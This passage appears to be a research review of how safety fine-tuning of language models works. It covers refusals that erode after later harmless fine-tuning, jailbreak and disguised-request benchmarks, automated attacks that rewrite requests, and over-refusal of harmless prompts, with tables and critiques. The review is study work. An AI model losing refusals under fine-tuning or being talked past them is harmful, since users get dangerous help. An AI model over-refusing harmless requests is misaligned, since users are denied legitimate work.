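The fixed refusal started with a loss of 6.74 (a perplexity of about 850), compared with 1.23 (about 3.4) for natural answers. The refusal was therefore very improbable at the start, and training pushed the model toward it about eight times as strongly as toward natural answers.

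Some of this difference may come from factors other than naturalness. The surprising opening of a short refusal dominates the average, while a long answer has many easily predicted tokens. Repeating one sentence also pushes the weights the same way for all four prompts, whereas the pushes from four different answers partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement doesn't separate the effects of length, relevance to the prompt and probability under the original model. A large first push also doesn't show that later training will easily undo the result.

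### Building natural answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), changes the answers in the safety data. For SFT, they instruct a chat version of the model to analyse how and why each prompt is harmful and then respond appropriately. The resulting answers explain the problem and steer the user towards something safer. The researchers discard empty or malformed answers and check samples from each category of harm. The answers written for Llama average 117 words, and only 0.2% open with a conventional refusal.

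For DPO, the model in training writes 50 answers to each prompt. One scoring model gives each answer a helpfulness score $r$, and another gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for harmless answers. Among the answers that are safe enough, the method prefers the one with the lowest product $r \times c$. Suppose a short refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and −5 for harm, while a careful explanation scores 2 and −3. Their products are −1 and −6, so the method picks the explanation even though the refusal is slightly safer.

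The dispreferred answer is normally the most harmful of the 50. If none is harmful, the method uses a poor or less helpful one. It drops prompts for which the model wrote no safe answer, which removed 34% of the prompts for Alpaca-7B and about 11% for Mistral and Vicuna. These may be the prompts on which the model most needed training.

### How much survives later training

In the SFT experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 harmless ones, and then on another 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They compared NEST with randomly chosen stock refusals and with the usual answers from each model's chat version. The table gives harmful response rates on AdvBench before and after the second round of training.

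| Model and source of harmful prompts | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do-Not-Answer | 49.26% → 74.83% | 46.51% → 63.77% | 28.83% → 58.73% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | 23.87% → 86.50% | 18.34% → 73.20% | 10.54% → 70.10% |
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | 41.86% → 79.83% | 37.74% → 68.70% | 35.07% → 60.61% |

NEST had the lowest harmful response rate in every comparison, but its share of safe answers on Mistral still fell from about 89% to 30%. On Qwen, the harmful response rate rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with fixed refusals, so NEST ended with the lower rate only because it started from a much lower one.

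Switching from fixed refusals to the chat model's usual answers lowered the final rates by 11 to 13 points. Switching from the usual answers to NEST lowered the rates by another 3 to 8 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not repeating a handful of sentences, even without a special instruction to explain the harm. Adding recovery examples, which start harmfully and then refuse, made the NEST models less safe before and after the later training.

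A further test with Llama gives clearer evidence that natural answers last longer. Zhang and colleagues continued training both models on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The share of AdvBench prompts refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the NEST model, so the gap between them grew from 7 to 18 percentage points.

Within each of the three SFT settings, models whose safe answers had lower perplexity tended to lose less safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all runs, the correlation was only 0.28. Zhang and colleagues recommend perplexity as a quick way to screen possible safety answers but don't claim that it causes the losses.

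NEST had a smaller advantage in other tests of the same Llama models, before any later training. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 35.6% of NEST's AdvBench answers unsafe, compared with 37.5% for the model trained on the chat model's usual answers and 44.6% for the model trained on fixed refusals. Highly specific harmful details appeared in 5.2%, 3.3% and 4.0% of their answers, respectively, though the differences were ten answers or fewer. NEST refused about as many of XSTest's unsafe prompts as the model trained on fixed refusals (75.5% against 76.0%) and about as many of its harmless ones (9.6% against 9.2%).

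The gains were smaller with DPO. Mistral gave almost no harmful answers after DPO on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs (0.06%), but later training on the Alpaca dataset raised the rate to 75.4%. With NEST pairs, the rate rose from 0.19% to 71.3%. NEST's final advantage was about 2 points for Alpaca-7B and 3 for Vicuna.

A separate experiment raises doubts about the NEST rule for choosing preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B the same candidate answers each time and changed only which safe answer DPO trained it to prefer. After later training, the harmful response rate was 60.8% with the NEST rule, 61.0% with a random safe answer, 58.6% with the safe answer of lowest perplexity and 65.8% with the one of highest perplexity. Natural wording seems to help a little, but the NEST rule, which multiplies two scores, did no better than random choice. The settings also appear to matter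 a lot, because the same method on Alpaca-7B gave a harmful response rate before later training of 13.3% in this experiment and 58.1% in the main one.

### Refusals overridden and restored

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a model learns to represent harmful requests during pretraining, and that safety training mainly connects this representation to a refusal in the last layers. Later training disturbs the connection, so the model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This explanation for the loss of refusals does not involve their wording.

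Guo and colleagues trained the released chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 256 or about 10,000 more safety examples. After this training, none of the models gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI. They then trained every version on just 100 random Alpaca examples, for five passes. The table shows harmful response rates before and after the Alpaca training.

| Model | As released | With 256 safety examples | With 10,000 safety examples |
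|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% → 75.4% | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% → 63.6% | 0% → 72.4% | 0% → 67.5% |

Using about forty times as many safety examples reduced the damage by 26 points on Llama and 5 on Qwen, but fell far short of preventing it. The versions trained on 256 examples started out safer than the released models but ended up less safe.

The later training was also fairly harsh, lowering the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training only LoRA adapters instead of all the weights kept Llama's harmful response rates between 2.4% and 24.5%, but they rose to between 31% and 59% with 5,000 Alpaca examples.

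The lost refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the harmful response rate back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Making the model begin with "I'm sorry" also reduced the rate without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. A fixed opening adds no knowledge about harm, so this is good evidence that later training had left much of that knowledge in place. The result also fits the earlier experiments by Qi and colleagues, in which refusals depended heavily on the first few tokens.

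Their evidence that the fault lies specifically in the last layers is weaker. They copied the final layer's activity at the first answer position from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying. But after the final layer, the model only turns that activity into token probabilities, so copying it would restore most of the difference even if the damage began in an earlier layer.

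The two accounts are compatible because a stock refusal could be improbable under the original model and also depend on a fragile connection near the output. But if that connection is fragile, rewording the refusal can help only to a limited extent, which would fit the modest gains from NEST.

### Safety data that resemble later training data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues tested whether a model loses its refusals more easily when its safety data resemble the later training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ranked the safety examples by similarity to the later data, using the internal activity of a chat model without safety training, and selected the most similar, the least similar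 or a random set.

The table gives harmful response rates after later training on one of two harmless datasets.

| Safety examples | Later training on Alpaca | Later training on dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, most similar | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000, random | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000, least similar | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000, most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000, random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
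| 5,000, least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| Full set of about 7,700 | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The least similar examples gave rates 3 to 7 points lower than the most similar ones, a consistent but small effect that could be partly noise. A random set of 1,000 examples did worse than either extreme on Alpaca, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. When the later data contained 100 harmful answers, the order reversed for the 5,000-example sets, with 67.0% for the most similar and 69.7% for the least similar. The largest difference Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.3 points, comes from a run in which they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data.

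The number of examples mattered more. Using the full set instead of 1,000 random examples lowered the final rates by 24 percentage points on Alpaca and 19 on dialogue summaries. Most of this advantage existed before the later training, when the rates were 21.7% with 1,000 random examples and 3.3% with the full set.

Timing may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who found that safety examples worked best when they had the same style as the later training data. Xiao and colleagues added the examples during that later training, where they could counteract its effects. Hsiung and colleagues used theirs beforehand, so later training on similar material could overwrite what the model had learned from them.

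### Safety reasoning in 1,000 examples

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so safety data can include explanations in the reasoning as well as in the answer. But training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of test prompts on average, compared with 80.7% for the corresponding safety-trained chat model.

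Wang and colleagues built their dataset, also called STAR-1, by collecting about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removing duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with a written safety policy for its category and produced both the reasoning and the final answer. GPT-4o scored every result for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and 2,368 got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

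They trained five R1-distilled models on these examples for five passes. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score on four benchmarks rose to 93.3%. Its score on WildJailbreak's disguised requests rose from 50.0% to 87.6%, so the improvement extended well beyond plain requests. Its average score on five reasoning tests fell by 3 points, though the average fall across the five models was only 1.1 points.

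Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *R1-ACT* that reasoning models already have most of the knowledge they need to refuse. In a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, these models were about as good as ordinary chat models at telling the two apart. Asking an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether each request was harmful before answering reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 82.7% to 51.0%.

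Their training data, R1-Act, make this judgement part of the reasoning. Each example restates the request, assesses whether it is harmful and then reasons about a solution. GPT-4o writes the assessment in one sentence. For harmful requests, a fixed sentence then ends the reasoning, and the example has no final answer. The data contain 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with full reasoning and helpful answers. Examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 in STAR-1. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 90 minutes on one graphics card.

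### Direct refusals on the same reasoning model

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared both datasets with DirectRefusal, an existing set that pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. They trained the same model, s1.1-7B, on each set and on ten examples from it. The safety column averages three benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, and the reasoning column averages four tests.

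| Training data | Safe answers | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% | 18.5% |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% | – |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% | 40.7% |
| STAR-1, 10 examples | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% | – |
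| R1-Act, 959 examples | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% | 21.1% |
| R1-Act, 10 examples | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% | – |

With the full datasets, written reasoning gave no advantage in refusing unfamiliar harmful requests. DirectRefusal matched the other two on the three benchmarks and did much better on BeaverTails. A different automatic judge scored BeaverTails, so the size of that gap is uncertain. R1-Act's high rate there may also reflect a greater tendency to answer borderline requests.

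R1-Act caused much less over-refusal, but this may be due more to its harmless examples than to its reasoning. STAR-1 also contains detailed reasoning, yet it made the model refuse about half of the harmless XSTest prompts. In the small run, all ten R1-Act examples were harmful, and the model answered only 43.8% of the harmless prompts.

Ten examples were evidently enough to make the model refuse. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training activates knowledge already in the model, as In and colleagues had argued. The model's earlier training may explain much of this result. s1.1-7B appears to derive from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave safe answers to 82.8% of the same prompts, so the ten examples may have restored refusals that reasoning training had suppressed. A model with no earlier safety training might well need more examples. With ten STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B also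 refused about 70% of harmless prompts, so it had not learned when to refuse.

The damage to reasoning was far greater than Wang and colleagues had found. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference. They attribute the damage to a mismatch between the model's usual way of writing and the training answers, which other models or people had written. To fix this, they have the model rewrite each piece of reasoning and each answer in its own words, then train it on the result.

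Rewriting DirectRefusal this way raised reasoning accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, while safety fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With R1-Act, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 42.3% and safety stayed the same. STAR-1 improved by only 3.4 points. This supports the broader idea behind NEST, that training a model on answers closer to its own wording disturbs it less. However, Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the refusals survived later training.

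### Matching the reasoning to the request

A brief safety assessment may be enough for a plain harmful request and too little for a disguised one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, model a disguised prompt as the average of one harmful idea and $k$ harmless ones:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_k),$$

where $c_0$ is the harmful idea. With one harmless idea, the harmful part is half of the prompt, and with nine it is a tenth. Under their simplified assumptions, the number of safety-related reasoning steps needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to $k$.

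Qwen3-1.7B showed a matching pattern. On the most complex jailbreaks tested, safety made up 24.8% of the model's reasoning when it refused and 6.4% when it complied. The cause could run the other way, though, because a model that is about to refuse is more likely to write about safety.

Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO) starts with supervised fine-tuning on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, which teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a separate safety assessment. Reinforcement learning then uses 300 jailbreaks from the WildTeaming data, 100 plain harmful requests from STAR-1 and some harmless prompts. A copy of the original model scores the assessment 1 if its depth suits the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is invalid. It also scores the final answer 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. A correct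 refusal therefore scores a total of 1 after a shallow assessment and 2 after a suitable one.

Wei and colleagues compared RAPO with STAR-1 and with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The first two columns of results show harmful response rates on disguised requests. MMLU-Pro is a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU-Pro |
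|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.6% | 62.3% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 6.9% | 21.3% | 90.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer reward only | 11.6% | 38.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 2.7% | 7.4% | 90.4% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, none | 31.2% | 68.7% | 96.0% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, STAR-1 | 19.4% | 49.4% | 77.8% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, answer reward only | 20.3% | 42.5% | 95.2% | 30.6% |
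| DeepSeek 1.5B, RAPO | 5.7% | 5.6% | 93.6% | 30.3% |

RAPO's largest improvements are on WildJailbreak, but these are weak evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar sources, because WildJailbreak comes from the same project as RAPO's 300 training jailbreaks. SORRY-Bench is a better test, and RAPO still had the lowest rates there. Two automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request to get past the model succeeded 15% and 14% of the time on the DeepSeek model after RAPO training, compared with 55% and 26% after STAR-1 training. On Qwen3-1.7B, RAPO's advantage over STAR-1 against these attacks was only 3 to 6 percentage points.

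Wei and colleagues also varied the rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. The harmful response rate on WildJailbreak was 36.1% after the initial SFT. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 22.3% when they rewarded only the final answer, and to 15.8% when they also rewarded the assessment. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from rewarding the right answer, and a smaller part came from judging the reasoning.

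Without the initial SFT, rewarding only the answer did worse, at 31.4%. This is the best evidence here that learning to write a safety assessment helps a model refuse disguised requests. The SFT may also have helped by making refusals more common, which gave the model more correct answers to learn from. Wei and colleagues could have tested this with an initial stage of direct refusals on the same prompts, but they didn't run one. Direct refusals did well in the comparison by Xie and colleagues, so it remains unproven that written reasoning generalises better than refusal alone.

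## Harmless requests refused because they resemble the training data

Safety examples often teach a model to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as Bianchi and colleagues found with LLaMA 7B. These mistakes show which features of the training prompts the model has learned to react to.

One suggested cause is that the model reacts to individual words. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) argues that verbs such as "kill" and "attack" mostly appear in safety data next to harmful aims and refusals, so the model learns to refuse when it sees the verb, even if someone is asking how to kill a background process on a computer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that this shortcut extends well beyond alarming words.

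### Harmless parts of harmful prompts

Suppose a training prompt asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Most of the request is harmless, including the phrase "Can you help me" and the tasks of creating a video and endorsing a product. The training example pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, and nothing in the loss indicates which part made it harmful. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts that the model learns to associate with refusal.

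In the experiments, a trigger is a whole harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one. To extract triggers, the researchers gave each harmful training prompt to GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in it and rewrote it with as few changes as possible to remove the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access the cabinet and retrieve them "legally and securely". The researchers then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new prompt, and repeated the process if it refused.

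GPT-4o also wrote three looser versions of each trigger. The first only changed the wording, the second could drop one element of the request, and the third could drop several. The filing-cabinet request ended up as a question about how to safely obtain documents from an office.

Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned an uncensored Llama 3 8B on harmful prompts paired with refusals, weighted by $\alpha$ in the loss, and on harmless Alpaca examples, weighted by $1-\alpha$. The table shows how often the model refused the triggers.

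| Harmless test prompts | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | With Alpaca ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column mostly confirms that a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything. The last column is more informative. Rewording the triggers hardly changed the refusal rate, so the model hadn't just memorised strings from the training prompts. Dropping several elements lowered the rate by 26 points, as one would expect if the model reacts to the content that harmless and harmful prompts share.

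They also looked for this resemblance inside Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. They measured how similar two prompts were by the cosine similarity of the model's internal activity at the last token, averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onwards. For each harmless prompt in Koala, a collection of ordinary dialogue requests, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. The prompts the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the prompts it answered were to theirs.

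This evidence is weaker than it looks because the similarity was measured after safety training, when the model already refused about 95% of the triggers. Activity in the later layers at the last token probably reflects what the model is about to do, so any prompt it is about to refuse might resemble the triggers for that reason alone. Measuring the similarity before safety training would better test whether resemblance causes refusal.

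### Helpful answers to the triggers

If the triggers cause over-refusal, teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers. The harmless half of the data in Less is Safer has a similar purpose, but Xue and colleagues built their examples directly from the harmful training prompts.

They tried this with ordinary SFT, prefilled SFT, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Prefilled SFT puts a compliant opening before each refusal, much like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used. The figures below are plain averages over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

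| Method and model | Harmless prompts refused: before | With Alpaca | With triggers | Harmful prompts not refused: before | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3 | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5 | 3.9% | 67.5% | 28.5% | 85.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Prefilled SFT, Llama 2 | 13.8% | 57.3% | 22.2% | 48.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3 | 6.5% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 83.4% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

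Training with the triggers led to less than half as much over-refusal as training with Alpaca, although it used about one-ninetieth as many harmless examples. But the models also failed to refuse another 3 to 11 percent of harmful prompts. These averages put SFT refusals above the level before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings them below it. The models trained on triggers still refused more than half of the hard prompts in OR-Bench.

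In the runs with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of school arithmetic problems and 99.1% of database queries after SFT. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands such as "drop" and "inject" can sound dangerous, but arithmetic problems hardly resemble harmful requests, so this model had apparently learned to refuse nearly everything. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a similar mixture, and it lost only about 2 points of general helpfulness. The Alpaca runs may therefore have used poor settings, which would make the triggers look better than they are.

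The scoring is also crude because it searches for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". It can miss a refusal that is worded differently, and it can count a helpful answer as a refusal because it contains an apology.

A smaller comparison is better evidence that matching matters. After training on the original triggers, the Llama 3 model refused 21.1% of the Koala prompts. The rate was 54.6% when the harmless training prompts had one element dropped, 60.3% when they had several dropped, and 57.2% with Alpaca. The loosely matched prompts were therefore about as poor as generic ones at preventing over-refusal. On SORRY-Bench, the model failed to refuse 8.0% of harmful requests after training on the original triggers, 3.5% and 4.2% after training on the loosely matched prompts, and 1.4% after training on Alpaca. Dropping one element greatly increased refusals on Koala but hardly changed how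 often the model refused the triggers themselves, which is odd, so the result needs repeating.

### How training on one prompt affects another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions for others. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so teaching it to refuse one request also changes its answers to other requests. For a small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the change in the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ is approximately

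$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores for $x$, so it depends on the answer in the training example. The kernel $K(x',x)$ turns this into a change in the token scores for $x'$, and $A(x')$ turns the new scores into log-probabilities. The kernel is

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top},$$

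where $z$ stands for the token scores and $\theta$ for the weights. It is large when the scores for both prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways.

Suppose a model has one weight for each of three features: the prompt asks how to do something, it contains the word "kill", and it is about a person. The refusal score is the sum of the weights for the features that are present. "How do I kill my neighbour?" has all three, "How do I kill a Python process?" has the first two, and "How do I bake bread?" has only the first. A training step that teaches the model to refuse the first prompt might add 0.1 to each weight. The refusal scores would rise by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score for the harmless Python question would rise two thirds as much as the score for the harmful one.

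Computing the full kernel for a large model is impractical, so Lu, Xu and colleagues estimated it for only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They used 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless but harmful-looking prompts from XSTest, and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The kernel was particularly large between the harmful and the harmful-looking prompts, and it stayed about the same throughout supervised fine-tuning.

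In three models, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose together during training. In the early and middle stages of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about a 10% probability of giving a stock refusal even to an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

Some of the similarity probably comes from the choice of prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's unsafe prompts to contrast with its safe ones, so the two groups share words and sentence patterns that Alpaca lacks. The reported kernel values also measure only the size of the effect, not its direction. The kernel was larger between harmful-looking and ordinary prompts than among ordinary prompts, so by the same reasoning, helpful answers to Alpaca prompts should generalize especially well to harmful-looking ones. We can't tell from the kernel's size which influence will prevail.

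### Separating harmful prompts from harmful-looking ones

Their remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a short stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses no answers, only 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF and 250 harmful-looking ones from XSTest. It trains the model to give similar internal representations to prompts in the same group and different ones to prompts in different groups. For each prompt, the loss is

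$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \sum_{p} e^{\gamma[1-m-s_p]_+^2} \sum_{n} e^{\gamma[s_n-m]_+^2}\right),$$

where $s_p$ is its cosine similarity to a prompt in its own group, $s_n$ is its similarity to one in the other group, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $m = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 16$, a harmful prompt and a harmful-looking one with a similarity of 0.9 contribute a factor of about 860. At 0.3 the factor is only 1.04. Most of the training therefore goes into separating the pairs that the model represents as most alike.

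Lu, Xu and colleagues apply the loss at a middle layer and freeze all later layers, and training this way takes less than a minute. One step in their proof that separating the representations shrinks the kernel requires the product of two vectors' lengths to be no larger than their inner product, but it is always at least as large. Their measurement is better evidence. The kernel between the two groups fell substantially, while the other kernels changed only slightly.

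They then ran the usual safety training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. For one comparison model, the SFT data also included the harmful-looking XSTest prompts with helpful answers. The harmless column below averages four outside benchmarks and excludes XSTest because its prompts were in the training data.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe on harmful prompts | MMLU |
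|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary safety training | 77.5% | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | XSTest prompts added | 77.5% | 77% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive stage first | 88.3% | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary safety training | 72.0% | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest prompts added | 77.5% | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 88.0% | 94% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 81.8% | 93% | 61% |
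| Llama-3-8B | XSTest prompts added | 81.8% | 91% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage first | 91.5% | 91% | 59% |

The contrastive stage increased the share of harmless prompts answered by 10 to 16 points, with little or no loss of safety. Adding the same XSTest prompts to SFT helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from having seen them. (For the smallest model, the paper gives one of the four harmless benchmarks as 83% in some tables and 93% in others. The average above uses the lower figure.)

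General ability fell somewhat. Llama lost 5 points on difficult science questions and 6 on another question-answering test, although Qwen2.5-7B improved on science. For the two larger models, a judge model preferred the answers from ordinary safety training slightly more often. The smallest model won 51.8% of these comparisons after three passes over the contrastive data, but only 44.3% after five.

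The harmful prompts came from HH-RLHF and the harmless but harmful-looking ones from XSTest, so the loss could have taught the model to recognize a prompt's source instead of whether it was harmful. One experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests it didn't, because the model still learned to refuse XSTest's harmful prompts. A model that judged by source would have treated those prompts as harmless.

### Over-refusal without any refusals in the data

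In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) claimed that safe answers to toxic prompts do not cause over-refusal. They tested this by training models to be safe without showing them any refusals.

They first fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, which left it willing to answer harmful ones, and collected 1,000 of its answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They then trained the base model on these answers and 20,000 Alpaca examples, teaching it to imitate the Alpaca answers and avoid the harmful ones.

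The loss for the harmful answers is based on the earth mover's distance, the lowest total cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. Moving probability costs more when the two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, are further apart. The exact distance is slow to compute, so Lu, Sinha and Varakantham increase a lower bound on it instead. Leaving out constants, this gives

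$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \left\lVert e_{y_t} - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_v \right\rVert^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the harmful answer, $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. If the harmful token is "bomb", moving its probability to "explosive" hardly lowers the loss, because the embeddings are probably close. Moving it to an unrelated word lowers the loss much more. A simpler penalty on the harmful answer's probability has no such preference.

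With this method and only 100 harmful answers as training data, LLaMA 7B gave harmful answers to 5 of 518 test prompts. The count was 55 with the simpler penalty and 80 with ordinary SFT on safe answers to 100 toxic prompts.

But the models still over-refused. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham trained models with the distance-based loss, the simpler penalty and SFT on safe answers, and measured safety and over-refusal at several points in training. At first the models were unsafe and rarely refused XSTest's harmless prompts. They then became safer but refused more of those prompts, and the results for all three methods fell along the same curve.

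The experiment shows that a model can learn to over-refuse even when its safety training data contains no refusals. Refusals could still contribute when they are present, because over-refusal can have more than one cause. All three methods used the same toxic prompts. In the learning-dynamics formula, replacing the answer changes $G$, while the kernel $K$ depends on the prompts and the model's weights. Pushing the model away from harmful answers to one prompt should therefore also affect its answers to similar harmless prompts. After pretraining, base models can already continue a refusal, so a refusal is a natural alternative.

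The two accounts are therefore compatible if we slightly broaden the claim about triggers: training can tie harmless cues to avoiding a direct answer, whether or not the data contain a refusal. Lu is the first author of both papers on over-refusal, and the later one also traces the problem to similarity between prompts. The wording of safe answers may still matter, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues even when those openings contain no explicit refusal.

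Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also concluded that the training method has little effect on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. That holds for the three methods they compared, but the contrastive stage later improved the trade-off by changing how models represent the prompts.

To contrast with their 1,000 harmful prompts, researchers generated 3,335 harmless prompts containing the same toxic words and added them to the training data with helpful answers. LLaMA 7B was less safe when trained with these examples than without them, and stronger penalties on harmful answers made it reply in languages other than English.

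Two differences in design may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of the trigger-matched examples. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful wording and kept the harmless parts, whereas these prompts kept the toxic words. Xue and colleagues also trained their model to refuse the harmful prompts. The model here learned only what to avoid, while more than three times as many examples encouraged it to answer prompts with the same toxic words.

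### One cause for two kinds of mistake

A model that relies on surface wording is likely to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and answer harmful requests that avoid them. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives examples of both from a single safety-trained model. The model overreacted to the word "kill" in harmless requests, but sometimes missed harmful intent behind phrases such as "for educational purposes".

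Comparing many models doesn't settle whether refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones share a cause. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) cites OR-Bench's finding that safer models also tend to over-refuse more. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on wording, the ones that relied on it most should make more of both mistakes. The OR-Bench pattern suggests instead that they differ mainly in how readily they refuse. Refusing more readily reduces one mistake but increases the other, which could hide a shared cause.

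A change that reduces both over-refusal and unsafe answers would be more convincing. The contrastive stage did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but for the two larger models it reduced only over-refusal.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from changing single words in prompts for eight models. In each harmless prompt, the researchers replaced the word that pushed the model most strongly towards refusal with a less alarming synonym. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced an unimportant word. A similar change to harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, so the same sensitivity to wording affects both kinds of request.

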